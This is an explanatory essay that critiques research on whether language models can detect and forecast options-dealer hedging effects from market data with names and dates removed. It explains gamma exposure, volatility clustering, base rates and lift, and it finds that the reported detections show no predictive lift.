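# Can language models forecast markets from data stripped of names and dates?

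## What would it mean for a language model to read a market without dates or names?

A row of market data can look like this: "SPY, 15 March 2024: Net GEX −$32.9B, Flip $485". SPY is the ticker, or trading symbol, of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Net GEX, short for net gamma exposure, estimates the dollar value of the fund's shares that option dealers must trade when its price moves by 1%. The flip is the price at which that estimate changes sign. Replacing the ticker and date with generic labels turns the row into "Day T+0, INDEX_1: Net GEX −$32.9B, Flip $485" and leaves the numbers unchanged.

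Both versions come from Regan and Xie's *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* (2026), which tests what a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) can detect in such data. A snapshot is the set of numbers that goes into one prompt. Replacing its labels with neutral ones is called anonymisation, though some researchers prefer "obfuscation", "masking" or "blinding". Besides the ticker and the date, Regan and Xie remove the day of the week, notes about events such as central bank meetings, and remarks on how turbulent the market is. They keep the gamma figures, the split between call and put options, the current price, the flip, and some measures of how concentrated the positions are.

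### Why researchers take the labels off

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, but it may cover anything that happened before then, including what journalists wrote about it afterwards. This is a problem for backtests, which test a forecasting method on past data. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly "predicts" the stock market crash of 2008. The model may have used only information available at the time, or it may have drawn on accounts of the crash in its training text. This problem, called look-ahead bias, makes a forecast look better than it is because the model was trained on text that revealed the outcome.

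Regan and Xie (2025), in *Inferring Latent Market Forces*, had the same worry about option data. If a model is shown SPY with strongly negative gamma on 27 January 2021, it might answer correctly because of what it has read about GameStop, the video-game retailer whose shares were then soaring in a famous squeeze. The worry is reasonable, since Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found that a model's stock forecasts do better on dates it seems to remember.

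Anonymisation is an easy way to stop a model from recalling what the market did on a particular day. It works only if the remaining numbers don't reveal the day, and a price near $485 is already something of a clue. Even if it works perfectly, it only rules out memory of that day as the source of a correct answer, and the answer still may not be a forecast.

### Describing, forecasting and earning

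Studies of this kind tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

A model **describes** a market when it identifies a pattern already in the input. Given "Net GEX −$32.9B", it answers that dealers are "short gamma" and that their hedging should make price moves larger. The input includes the minus sign, and the link from negative gamma to larger moves is standard theory that the model could have learned from many explanations of options. To test a description, a researcher needs a reference answer computed from the same numbers, plus many snapshots without the pattern to check whether the model recognizes that it is absent. The test doesn't depend on what the market did the next day. A natural baseline is a few lines of code that check the sign.

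A **forecast** is a claim about an outcome that is not in the input, such as the size of tomorrow's move. The researcher has to measure the outcome after the snapshot ends, using a method chosen beforehand, and make sure the model isn't recalling it from training. The cleanest way to prevent recall is to use outcomes later than the training cutoff. The researcher must also compare the model's score with, at a minimum, how often the outcome happens anyway and how well a simple rule predicts it.

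A forecast is **profitable** if somebody who trades on it ends up with more money than they would have had otherwise. Testing this requires realistic prices, trading costs, and a rule that turns each answer into a position. In *The New Quant*, a survey of language models in trading, Fu (2025) also asks for turnover (how much the strategy trades), capacity (how much money it can handle), and comparisons against naive strategies.

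Regan and Xie's 2025 paper reports figures on description, forecasting and profit. The model detected dealer-hedging patterns in 71.5% of tests, which is at most evidence of description. The paper also says that 91.2% of the detections "materialised" in later market behaviour, which sounds like forecasting. Profits from trading on the detections shrank to about nothing over the year. Regan and Xie acknowledge the gap between forecasting and profit, and say they are testing the model's grasp of market mechanics, not its ability to make money. They are much less careful about the step from description to forecasting, because they treat the 91.2% as proof that the patterns have predictive power, and a percentage on its own cannot prove that.

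Forecasting and earning can come apart too. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested models trained on sequences of numbers instead of text. One of them ranked the next day's moves in Nasdaq-100 futures slightly better than chance over 349 trading sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.116 between forecast and outcome. Trading on the direction of its forecasts made $4,682. Buying and holding the same contract throughout made $13,587. (The ranking signal also vanished in a later sample, so it may never have been real.)

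### Why the size of a move is easier to forecast than its direction

The outcome a study picks matters a great deal. A return is the relative change in an asset's price over some period, so an asset that goes from $100 to $101 has returned 1%. Volatility is the size of price moves regardless of direction, and analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of returns. A market that alternates between returns of +2% and −2% is very volatile, even though its average return is zero.

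Daily returns are close to unpredictable. Engle's Nobel lecture in economics, *Risk and Volatility* (2004), examines the S&P 500 from 1963 to 2003. The average daily return was 0.03% and the standard deviation was 0.94%, so the upward drift was about a thirtieth the size of an ordinary day's noise. In the data since 1990, today's return was almost no help in predicting the returns of the following days. But squared returns, which keep the size of each return and drop its sign, were positively correlated with their own past at every lag Engle plotted.

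Large price moves tend to follow large ones, and small moves tend to follow small ones, a pattern called volatility clustering. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, found it in futures, bonds, currencies and commodities, in some cases with monthly data going back to 1871. The pattern fades slowly. On the curve they fitted to daily data, the correlation between the sizes of two moves falls by only about half when the delay between them becomes five times as long. Engle attributes the clustering to news, which moves prices and comes in bunches around wars, elections and central bank meetings. Traders also take a while to agree on what a piece of news is worth, and prices jump about until they do.

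So a very dull rule, "tomorrow will be about as volatile as today", is already a decent forecaster. The standard refinement is a model called GARCH(1,1), which forecasts tomorrow's variance (the square of volatility) as a weighted average:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = 0.004\,\bar\sigma^2 + 0.941\,\sigma^2_t + 0.055\,r^2_t$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the long-run average variance, $\sigma^2_t$ is the forecast that the model made for today, and $r_t$ is today's actual return. The weights are the ones Engle estimated for the S&P 500. Suppose that the long-run volatility and today's forecast are both 1%, and the market then moves by 3%. Tomorrow's variance comes to 0.004 + 0.941 + 0.055 × 9 = 1.44, which is a volatility of 1.2%. If the market hadn't moved at all, the forecast would have slipped to 0.97%. It makes no difference whether the 3% was a rise or a fall, because the formula squares it. (Engle's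 preferred version does give falls more weight.)

GARCH forecasts volatility better than early tests suggested. In *The Story of GARCH*, a short memoir, the model's inventor, Bollerslev (2022), recalls that for years it looked useless because its forecasts explained almost none of the variation in squared daily returns. But a single day's squared return is a very noisy measure of that day's volatility. When Bollerslev and Torben Andersen measured volatility from price changes within the day, the same kind of forecast explained as much as half of the variation. He adds that the simple model has been hard to beat on new data, even with more elaborate versions. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) reports much the same about HAR, another simple benchmark, which combines average volatility over the past day, week and month.

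Models can beat these rules. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) found that one pretrained model beat HAR on about 70% of 50 assets. But a model's gain over HAR may come from a simple rule in its input. In Upadhyay's test, one model beat HAR at forecasting volatility over the next five minutes, by about 3% on Nasdaq futures. A plain moving average of past squared returns, which was already part of the model's input, beat HAR by more.

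### Base rate and lift

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs over all days, whether or not the model flagged them. Without it, a success rate is close to meaningless. Imagine a study that counts a flag as confirmed if the index moves by more than 0.1% in either direction the next day. If returns followed a bell curve with Engle's standard deviation of 0.94%, about nine days in ten would pass. Here is an invented set of results for 200 days:

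| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 126 | 14 | 140 | 90% |
| Not flagged | 54 | 6 | 60 | 90% |
| All days | 180 | 20 | 200 | 90% |

The model's detection rate, the share of snapshots in which it reports the pattern, is 70%. Its materialisation rate, the share of those detections that are then borne out in the market, is 90%. Both rates look good, but a detection carries no information about the next day. Reporting the pattern at random in 70% of snapshots would be expected to produce the same table.

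This shows up in the lift, which is the outcome's frequency on flagged days divided by its frequency on the comparison days. Here it is 90% ÷ 90% = 1. A lift above 1 means the outcome is more common after a flag, and a lift below 1 means it is less common. The lift depends on which days are used for comparison. If only 30 of the 60 unflagged days had been confirmed, the lift would be 1.8 against the unflagged days but about 1.15 against all days, because most days are flagged. Either comparison is defensible if the study states which one it used.

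Because volatility clusters, a model's lift can be well above 1 even if the model does no better than a simple rule that predicts a large move after every large move. In another invented case, 50 of 200 days come right after a large move. Large moves occur on 30 of those 50 days and on 30 of the other 150, so the base rate is 60 in 200, or 30%. A model that flags exactly those 50 days is right 60% of the time, for a lift of 2, but the simple rule flags the same days and gets the same lift. A better test for volatility compares flagged and unflagged days that were equally turbulent beforehand. If the lift remains, the model has probably found something that the simple rule misses.

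### Who relies on these claims

Traders are the obvious users. A false claim costs them money because they pay commissions and spreads to trade on noise, though they find out fairly soon that it is false.

The less obvious users are the people who manage and supervise risk. Regan and Xie suggest that risk managers could treat a model's detections as early warnings of volatility, and their 2026 paper proposes that trading firms use its output to help set exposure limits. Because the trading profits faded, the paper presents the method as a tool for risk management and market surveillance. This drops the claim about profit but not the claim to forecast, since a warning of volatility is itself a forecast. A risk desk that tightens its limits on flagged days needs the flags to have lift and to beat the volatility model it almost certainly runs already.

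Mistakes here can also go unnoticed for longer. Banks summarise their exposure as value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred, and they report an overall risk figure to their regulators. In Engle's example for 24 November 2003, the forecast volatility of the S&P 500 was 0.76%, and under a bell curve the one-in-a-hundred loss is 2.33 times that, or 1.77%. If the bank had relied on a bad signal that the market was calm, and true volatility was 50% higher than forecast, losses beyond 1.77% would come on about six days in a hundred. The bank would hold too little capital against those losses, and its regulator would see the same wrong figure.

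## How does option dealers' hedging affect volatility?

An option gives its buyer the right to trade an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before an expiry date. A call is a right to buy, and a put is a right to sell. One contract on an American stock or fund normally covers 100 shares. The other party to the trade is often a dealer, or market maker, a firm that quotes prices for buying and selling options and hopes to earn the difference.

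When the dealer sells a call, it buys some of the underlying shares to avoid betting on where the market goes, and it has to keep adjusting that holding as the price moves. These adjustments are orders in the share market, so they can also move the price. Regan and Xie test whether a language model can recognise the conditions in which those orders would make price moves larger.

### How the hedge works

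An option's delta is the change in its price when the underlying share rises by $1. A call with a delta of 0.50 gains about 50 cents. Gamma is the change in delta for the same $1 rise. A call's delta rises towards 1 as the share price moves above the strike and falls towards 0 as the price moves below it, so the number of shares needed to hedge the call keeps changing.

Suppose a dealer has sold 1,000 calls, covering 100,000 shares, with a delta of 0.50 and a gamma of 0.02. The dealer holds 50,000 shares to be neutral, so that a small price rise earns it about as much on the shares as it loses on the calls. If the price rises by $1, delta becomes 0.52, so the dealer needs 52,000 shares and buys 2,000. If the price falls by $1, delta becomes 0.48 and the dealer sells 2,000.

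This dealer is "short gamma". It buys after rises and sells after falls, which amplifies both. A dealer that had bought the same calls would be "long gamma" and would dampen price moves by selling 2,000 shares after a rise and buying 2,000 after a fall. Dealers are short gamma on options they have sold and long gamma on options they have bought, whether the options are calls or puts. A dealer that has sold puts, for example, has to sell shares as the price drops.

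It is easy to get this backwards. Regan and Xie, in their 2025 paper, describe short-gamma dealers as "selling into rallies and buying into dips" and say that this amplifies price moves. Selling into rallies is what a long-gamma dealer does, and it would calm the market. (The prompt printed in their 2026 paper has the direction right.)

How much the hedging matters depends on how far an order of a given size moves the price. *Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets* (2025) derives a simple version of the feedback:

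$$\Delta S = \frac{\text{move without hedging}}{1 - \lambda G}$$

Here G is the number of shares that short-gamma dealers must buy for each $1 rise, and λ is the price change that each purchased share causes. In the example G is 2,000. If an order for 20,000 shares moves the price by $1, then λG is 0.1, and a $1 rise grows to $1.11. If the dealers are long gamma, G is −2,000 and the same rise shrinks to 91 cents. As λG approaches 1, the move given by the formula grows without limit, which is a crude model of a gamma squeeze. In a market as liquid as the S&P 500, λ is tiny, so dealers need an enormous position before their hedging noticeably affects the price.

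### Estimating gamma for the whole market

Outsiders can't see dealers' books. What they can see is open interest, the number of contracts outstanding at each strike. The usual estimate of gamma exposure multiplies open interest by gamma and adds up the results:

$$\text{GEX} = \sum_i \pm\left(\text{OI}_i \times \Gamma_i \times 100 \times S^2 \times 0.01\right)$$

OI is open interest, Γ is gamma, S is the price of the underlying asset, and the sum runs over all the options. Take 100,000 call contracts with a gamma of 0.02 on a fund priced at $500. The contracts cover 10 million shares, so a $1 move requires a trade of 200,000 shares. A 1% move is $5, which requires 1 million shares, and at $500 each those are worth $500 million. The price enters twice, once to turn 1% into dollars and once to turn shares into dollars, which is why the formula has S². (Regan and Xie's 2025 paper prints the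 formula without the 0.01, which would make the answer $50 billion. Their average for 2024 is about the same in both papers, so the slip is probably only in the printed formula.)

The formula assigns a plus sign to calls and a minus sign to puts. Open interest doesn't determine those signs, because every outstanding contract has both a buyer and a seller. They come from an assumption that customers sell calls to dealers and buy puts from them.

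The assumption has decent reasons behind it in index options. Baltussen, Da and colleagues (2021), in *Hedging demand and market intraday momentum*, point out that institutions buy index puts as insurance and often sell calls to earn the premium. They also list two other conditions, that a dealer that hedges is on one side of every contract and that it hedges exactly. Their data leave out private deals between institutions and banks, where many of the insurance puts are traded. The assumption can also fail when customers speculate. If the public rushes to buy calls, dealers are short those calls, and the formula counts them with the wrong sign.

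Even so, the crude estimate seems to contain some information. Baltussen and colleagues applied the same signs to S&P 500 index options from 1996 to May 2020 and looked at the last half hour of trading. Dealers do much of their hedging then because the market is liquid and they don't want to carry the risk overnight. When the previous day's estimate was negative, a market that had risen 1% by half an hour before the close tended to rise about another 0.07%. When the estimate was positive, the extra rise was under 0.01% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In equity futures generally, the late move tended to reverse over the next few days, which fits temporary pressure from hedging better than a reaction to news.

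### Same-day options

An option that expires on the day it trades is called a zero-days-to-expiration option, or 0DTE. Xiao (2024) reports on the Bank Underground blog that these contracts make up about half of S&P 500 options trading volume, up from 5% in 2016. *0DTEs Decoded* (Xu, 2025) reports that the exchange group Cboe was handling almost 2 million of them a day by 2025.

Options close to expiry worry people because gamma rises sharply for those struck near the current price. For a fund trading at $500 with volatility of 15% a year, the Black–Scholes formula gives an option struck at the current price a gamma of about 0.02 with a month to go and about 0.10 with a day to go. Hedging the same number of contracts then takes about five times as much trading per dollar of price movement.

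High trading volume doesn't always leave dealers with much to hedge. If some customers buy 50,000 contracts at a strike and others sell 50,000, dealers have no net position. Xu (2023), in *Volatility Insights*, describes the afternoon sell-off of 15 August 2023, which commentators blamed on one heavily traded put. More than 100,000 contracts had changed hands, but market makers ended the day short only about 3,000. Across all strikes, they were long about $2 billion of gamma when the sell-off began, so their hedging would have slowed it.

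The open-interest formula also misses contracts that traders open on the day they expire, because these never appear in an end-of-day count. *Traders dredge 0DTE data for intraday gamma insights*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that some bank research teams have begun adding same-day positions to their gamma indicators for this reason.

### What order flow shows about dealers

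Exchange records can show whether a dealer bought or sold in each trade, so researchers who use them don't have to assume the sign of dealers' positions. Xu works for Cboe, where all S&P 500 index options trade, and used a year of its records to calculate market makers' net position in options expiring that day, at half-hour intervals. The average was positive throughout the day, between $170 million and $670 million per 1% move, which is at most 0.17% of the roughly $400 billion of S&P futures that trade daily. Individual readings varied in sign, and at 3:30 p.m. the middle half ranged from −$1.1 billion to +$2.4 billion. Cboe earns money from these options and so has an interest in finding them harmless, but academic work points to the same conclusion.

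In *0DTEs: Trading, Gamma Risk and Volatility Propagation* (2023), Dim, Eraker and Vilkov measured market makers' inventory from order flow. According to *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning*, they found that dealers' net gamma in same-day options was positive on average, and that higher gamma went with lower volatility later in the day. Harbourfront Technologies' *Impact of zero DTE options on market* (2024) quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that the gamma in same-day open interest "unconditionally increases the underlying index volatility". In a lecture, Vilkov (2024) said that bursts of same-day options trading do not amplify the index's recent moves, although the link between that trading and index volatility had become slightly stronger over time.

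A correlation of this kind could arise if dealers happened to be long gamma in calm markets. Adams, Dim and colleagues, in *Do S&P500 Options Increase Market Volatility?* (2025), avoided this problem by using the exchange's calendar. Until May 2022, S&P 500 options did not expire every Tuesday and Thursday, so which days had same-day contracts did not depend on market conditions. According to the extracts in Quantpedia's *Do S&P500 0DTEs Options Increase Market Volatility?*, annualised volatility was 60 basis points lower on days with these contracts (14.4% instead of 15%, for example). The difference between weekdays disappeared once options expired every day.

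The study also traces the effect to hedging. It measures how much dealers must trade against the market's direction, scaled by the number of S&P 500 shares, and finds that same-day contracts raised this figure by 15 basis points on average. Dividing the 60 by the 15 gives the study's estimate that each extra basis point of hedging needs lowers volatility by 4. Positions that dealers had built up over earlier days or weeks, in options now about to expire, added 24 basis points. Positions opened that day added only 3, and hedging needs from all other options fell.

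Higher dealer gamma predicted lower volatility over the next 10 minutes, but the effect was gone after about an hour. This is good evidence for the hedging mechanism, but it doesn't help much with forecasting the next day's volatility from an end-of-day snapshot.

Dealers' hedging has related effects on individual stocks. Research has shown that dealers' first hedge of a new option position can carry the customer's information into the share price. Rebalancing an existing hedge carries no such information, so any effect it has comes only from buying or selling pressure. An earlier draft of *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* (Ni, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) attributed about 12% of a stock's average daily move, up or down, to this rebalancing, according to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders, Nasdaq Whales Show Market-Moving Clout With Options*. Barbon and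 Buraschi's *Gamma Fragility* finds that stock prices tend to keep moving in the same direction within the day when estimated dealer gamma is negative and to reverse when it is positive.

Same-day options could make the market more volatile even while dealers' hedging calms it. BNN Bloomberg's *Zero day options are reordering the way the stock market behaves* describes a study in which a one-standard-deviation increase in same-day option volume raised the S&P 500's daily volatility by almost 14%. This seems to conflict with the idea that hedging calms the market, but the study measured volume, which can be very high while dealers' net gamma is close to zero or positive.

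### When the formula is negative every day

Regan and Xie applied the formula to 242 days of 2024 option data on SPY, the S&P 500 fund. The result was negative every day, ranging from −$4.75 billion to −$40.69 billion and averaging −$19.87 billion. They interpret this as a structural change in the market, in which the growth of same-day options left dealers permanently short gamma.

That is hard to reconcile with the order-flow research, which finds dealers long gamma on average in the same-day contracts that are supposed to have caused the change. It also looks odd given the estimates by Baltussen and colleagues, which used the same signs on index options and were negative on 2,930 days and positive on 3,158. Dealers could in principle be short gamma in SPY options and long gamma in index options, but both track the same shares, so a dealer holding both needs to hedge only the total.

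A simpler explanation is that SPY puts had more total gamma than SPY calls on every day of the sample, which makes the formula's result negative no matter who holds the options. If a fund sells a put to a dealer to earn income, the dealer is long gamma, but the formula still counts the dealer as short. Professionals with better data also disagree about the sign. After one violent sell-off, the research firm Tier1 Alpha pointed to $74 billion of short gamma, while the bank Société Générale credited a quick return to positive gamma with calming the market, as Risk.net reported in *After the selloff, competing theories on dealer gamma*.

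Even the formula's sign is in some doubt. The 2026 paper, also using SPY, describes 30-day windows around February and March 2024 in which the sign flipped between 6 and 10 times, which would be impossible if it had been negative every day.

If the sign of gamma exposure really was constant, it couldn't distinguish volatile days from calm ones. The size of the estimate did vary, but its correlation with volatility was −0.01. Regan and Xie take this as evidence of a threshold, meaning that volatility depends on whether gamma exposure is negative, regardless of how negative it is. However, they would need days on both sides of the threshold to detect it, and they had days on only one side. They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past gamma exposure improves a volatility forecast made from past volatility alone. Of the five lag lengths they tried, only the two-day lag gave a significant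 result (p = 0.042). They say other versions of the test support this result, but one result of that strength in five attempts is weak evidence.

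## Did a language model detect dealer hedging from single-day snapshots?

In Regan and Xie's December 2025 study, gamma exposure was negative every day in the sample, so the correct answer to "are dealers short gamma?" was always yes. This makes it hard to tell a model that understands the question from one that tends to say yes. Regan and Xie nevertheless treat the 519 detections in 726 tests as evidence that the model reasons about causes.

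### What the model saw and how it had to answer

The data come from 242 trading days between 2 January and 31 December 2024. For each day, Regan and Xie took the closing record of options on SPY, usually for strikes within about 10% of the fund's price, and boiled it down to the gamma figures, the price, the flip and the concentration measures. Their five anonymisation steps then removed the date, the ticker and the other context. (About ten trading days are missing. The paper describes the gaps as evenly spread across the quarters, but its own table has 53 days for the first quarter, which had 61.)

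The software sent ten days per request and kept labels such as T+1 and T+2, which preserve the order of the days. Regan and Xie don't state whether the ten days were consecutive. If they were, and one prompt held all ten, the model could read the next day's price for nine of them. That would ruin a test of forecasting, though it wouldn't matter if the model only had to describe each day.

The researchers ran three tests on each day's data, one for each "framing" of what they regard as a single mechanism. They give numerical conditions for each framing.

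| Framing | Claimed effect of hedging | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma positioning | Short-gamma dealers amplify price moves | Net GEX below −$2 billion; price within 2% of the flip; "call gamma concentration" above 70% |
| Stock pinning | Hedging pulls the price towards a popular strike | Over 80% of open interest at the strike; price within 1% of it; under 5 days to expiry |
| 0DTE hedging | Dealers rebalance rapidly on expiry day | Expiry the same day; net GEX above $3 billion in size; gamma concentration above 75% |

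The study used two prompts. The neutral prompt contained the numbers and the question "Do you detect any structural market mechanics?", and it allowed the model to answer that it saw no pattern. The leading prompt added a label such as "NEGATIVE_GAMMA", hints from a rule-based detector, and the question "What patterns do you see?", with no way to give that answer.

The model also had to fill in three fields: WHO was under constraint (normally dealers), WHOM their hedging affected (such as traders betting on direction), and WHAT the constrained party was forced to do, with its consequence. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a rating of 60 or more counted as a detection.

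Regan and Xie don't name the model they used for the single-day tests. They cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and mention models with more than 175 billion parameters, but neither detail identifies the model. The GitHub listing for their code has tags for "gpt-4", "gpt-4o-mini" and "gpt-o3". *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* names OpenAI's o4-mini, but only for the 2,221 evaluations of 30-day windows. The single-day results therefore can't be attributed to a particular model, so there is no known training cutoff to compare with the 2024 data.

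### The headline results

| Framing | Detections, neutral prompt | Rate, neutral prompt | Rate, leading prompt | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma positioning | 168 of 242 | 69.4% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Stock pinning | 163 of 242 | 67.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0DTE hedging | 188 of 242 | 77.7% | 100% | 90.8% |
| All | 519 of 726 | 71.5% | 100% | 91.2% |

"Accuracy" here is the materialisation rate.

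The 100% result is unsurprising because the leading prompt had ruled out the answer "no". Regan and Xie describe it as a ceiling on the model's ability and treat the gap of 28.5 percentage points as a measure of the model's sensitivity to wording. The gap probably reflects the effect of removing an option at least as much as sensitivity to wording.

The neutral rate drifted from 68.2% in the first quarter to 73.6% in the fourth, which is stable enough. (The caption of one chart in the same paper has detection falling from 100% to 84% over the year. That may come from another run, but nothing in the paper explains it.)

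The high rate for 0DTE hedging is more puzzling. Regan and Xie say it suggests that models readily spot extreme concentrations of gamma at expiry. But the fields they list for the neutral prompt don't include an expiry date, so it isn't clear how the model could have told a same-day option from one expiring in a month. Most likely, the model answered yes because the prompt included a large negative gamma figure.

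### No day on which the answer should be "no"

A test of detection needs cases where the pattern is absent, because otherwise a model that can detect it looks the same as one that always reports it. By Regan and Xie's own formula, dealers weren't long gamma on any of the 242 days, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

A program that always prints "dealers are short gamma" would score 100% on this sample, and so would a one-line check for a minus sign. The model scored 69.4% on the framing closest to that check. If the pattern was present every day, the model missed it on 74 days.

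Regan and Xie compare their detection rate with 50%, which they call random chance. They correctly calculate that 242 days give more than 99% power to distinguish the observed rate from 50%. But a guesser scores 50% only by saying yes half the time. One who says yes 70% of the time scores 70%, and nothing in the study distinguishes the model from that guesser. The confidence scores don't help, because although Regan and Xie report that every detection exceeded the 60-point threshold, they defined a detection that way.

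Regan and Xie answer the objection about contrast by arguing that a year with a single regime is an unusually rigorous test, because the model can't exploit changes between regimes and has to identify the mechanism itself. A model can sometimes do well by distinguishing one group of days from another, but detection consists of finding a relevant difference. Regan and Xie also describe the 242 days as "structurally identical". If they were, the model gave different answers to essentially the same question, and something other than the structure led it to answer yes on 168 days and no on 74.

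Their later paper, *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning*, explains its move to longer windows by saying that "detecting universal patterns proves only pattern matching", and that a model shows reasoning by telling persistent regimes from transitional ones. The earlier paper fails this standard because its pattern was present on all 242 days.

The distance between the price and the flip varied from day to day, as did the concentration figures, so the model might have answered yes on the days that met the conditions in the first table and no on the others. That would be a much better result than 71.5% appears to be. Because the conditions are numerical, a researcher could check this in an afternoon by using a script to record whether each day met them and comparing the results with the model's answers. Regan and Xie don't report this comparison or how many days met the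 conditions.

Hardly any days may have met the conditions. Those for gamma positioning require a negative total and a "call gamma concentration" above 70%. When the formula gives a negative total, puts have more than half of the gamma, so the conditions contradict each other if the phrase means the calls' share. It might instead mean that the call gamma sits at a few strikes, but the paper doesn't define it. The pinning condition is also strange, because open interest in SPY is spread over many strikes and no single strike would normally have close to 80% of it.

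To pin a price near a strike, dealers have to sell when the price rises above it and buy when it falls below. Long-gamma dealers do this, and short-gamma dealers do the reverse. *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* acknowledges that pinning is "substantially more forceful" when gamma exposure is positive. Gamma positioning and pinning are therefore opposite effects, and on a day with strongly negative gamma exposure one should generally expect gamma positioning but not pinning. The model detected pinning on 163 of 242 such days. This is the closest the study comes to a false-alarm test, and the result is not encouraging, although some of these detections could be right because dealers can be long gamma at one strike while short overall.

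All of this assumes that the formula's sign is correct, which the order-flow research gives good reason to doubt. Professional estimates published in 2024 add to that doubt. *Long gamma puts brakes on post-election US stock rally*, an article on Risk.net, reports that Bank of America's analysts estimated market makers were long gamma by about $14 billion in early December and by a record $24 billion in July. Bloomberg (2024) quotes the strategist McElligott as saying in June that dealers' long gamma was "choking out" the index's ability to move from one close to the next. If these estimates are right, a model that answered "dealers are short gamma" on those dates was wrong about the market, even though it read the snapshot correctly.

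Regan and Xie accept that the formula is a simplification and can differ from dealers' true positions. They say this doesn't matter because they validated the detections against later market behaviour. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the 91.2% figure.

### What counted as confirmation

A detection "materialised" if the market then did something on a list.

| Prediction | Criterion | Reported success |
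|---|---|---|
| Volatility amplification | Next-day move above 0.3% | 89.2% |
| Directional follow-through | Next-day direction matches | 85.7% |
| Strike convergence | Price within 0.5% of the strike | 93.4% |
| 0DTE range expansion | Intraday range above 1% | 91.1% |
| Overall | Any criterion met | 91.2% |

None of the criteria involves a comparison with what would have happened anyway. A move of 0.3% is not a sign of amplification, because the index moves that much on most days. The S&P 500 closed at least 1% up or down on 50 days of 2024, according to *Market Attributes*, the monthly commentary of S&P Dow Jones Indices (Silverblatt, 2025). A bell curve that fits this count has a standard deviation of 0.78% and implies moves of more than 0.3% in either direction on about 70% of days. Real returns cluster more tightly around zero, so the true share is probably a little lower.

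The strike criterion may be even looser. SPY's most heavily traded options have strikes $1 apart, so a fund priced at $500 is never more than 50 cents, or 0.1%, from one of them. If any strike counts, the criterion is always met. Presumably the researchers meant the strike with the most open interest, but they don't say how or when they chose it. If they had fixed it in advance at the day's closing price, the next close would fall within 0.5% of it only about 48% of the time under the same bell curve, and 93.4% would be a very impressive result.

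It is also unclear whether each prediction had to pass its own test or could pass any of them. According to the last row of the table, meeting any criterion was enough. Suppose the price closes on a strike of $500. A next close between $497.50 and $502.50 counts as convergence, and a next close below $498.50 or above $501.50 counts as amplification, so every price meets at least one criterion. On this reading, the overall rate should be close to 100%. If all four tests applied to the same detections, it couldn't be lower than the 93.4% for convergence alone. So probably each framing had its own test and the last row is badly worded. Even then, the study counts a small price move as support for one framing and a large one as support for another.

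The direction test is hard to interpret. Dealers who are short gamma amplify rises and falls alike, so the theory doesn't predict a direction. Perhaps the test counted a success when the next day's move was in the same direction as the current day's, but then a success rate of 85.7% is barely believable, because one day's return predicts so little about the next.

The table's percentage for intraday range, the gap between the day's high and low, doesn't fit the criterion beside it. The model detected 0DTE hedging on 188 days. If 91.1% of those days had a range above 1%, that makes about 171 days. Silverblatt counts only 83 days in 2024 on which the S&P 500's range reached 1%, and the average range that year was 0.91%. SPY tracks the index very closely, so the difference between them can't account for 88 extra days. Perhaps Regan and Xie applied the test to fewer than half of the detections,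 or measured the range over several days, since their software also calculated returns three days ahead.

This makes the other rows difficult to use. There is no reason to trust the row for moves above 0.3% more than the one about ranges. Its 89.2% against a base rate of 70% would be a lift of about 1.3, which taken alone would be worth following up, but another part of the paper suggests the lift was 1.

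### The same accuracy when the model flagged every day

Regan and Xie conclude that with regime labels in the prompt, "detection increases to 100% while maintaining 91.2% accuracy". They offer this as support for their method because it shows how much the hints affected the answers. Taken literally, though, it seriously undermines the paper. If the model flags every day, its accuracy equals the base rate, which was 91.2%. Its accuracy was the same on the days it picked out without the labels, so its selections were no more accurate than flagging every day.

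The arithmetic suggests that the neutral prompt's accuracy figure was carried over from the leading prompt, rather than the reverse. The model made 168 detections of gamma positioning with the neutral prompt. If 155 of them materialised, the accuracy would be 92.3%, and if 156 did, it would be 92.9%, so no whole number gives the reported 92.5%. Nor can 163 pinning detections give 90.4%, or 188 detections of 0DTE hedging give 90.8%. But all three percentages are possible with 239 days, as 221, 216 and 217 successes. The 242-day sample would shrink to 239 if the last three days were dropped for lack of a three-day return, though a total of 240 also fits the percentages. The accuracy column therefore probably describes nearly every day in the sample.

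For the neutral prompt, the paper reports 472 confirmations in 519 detections, or 90.9%. Comparing this with the all-days figure of 91.2% gives a rough version of the table the study lacks. The middle row comes from subtraction, which assumes the same days counted as confirmed under both prompts.

| | Tests | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with the neutral prompt | 519 | 472 | 90.9% |
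| Not flagged | 207 | 190 | 91.8% |
| All | 726 | 662 | 91.2% |

The lift is 0.99 against unflagged tests and just under 1 against all tests. The market did what the theory predicted slightly more often when the model had flagged nothing, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The model's choice of days probably carried no information about this outcome. Later market behaviour could support the detections only if it had been different on days without them, so it can't be used to argue that the formula's errors don't matter.

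The study's other statistical support is the Granger test, which was significant at only one of five lags. Five independent tests at the usual 5% level produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time. The lags overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower. Regan and Xie corrected for multiple testing when they assessed their detection rates, but not for the Granger test. In their strongest version of the test, which used day-to-day changes in both series, p was 0.021.

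A stronger p-value would have added little evidence that the model detected dealer hedging. The Granger test uses only gamma exposure and volatility, so its result doesn't depend on the model's answers. At best, the test shows that the input contains some information about future volatility. Showing that the model can extract that information would require a separate test.

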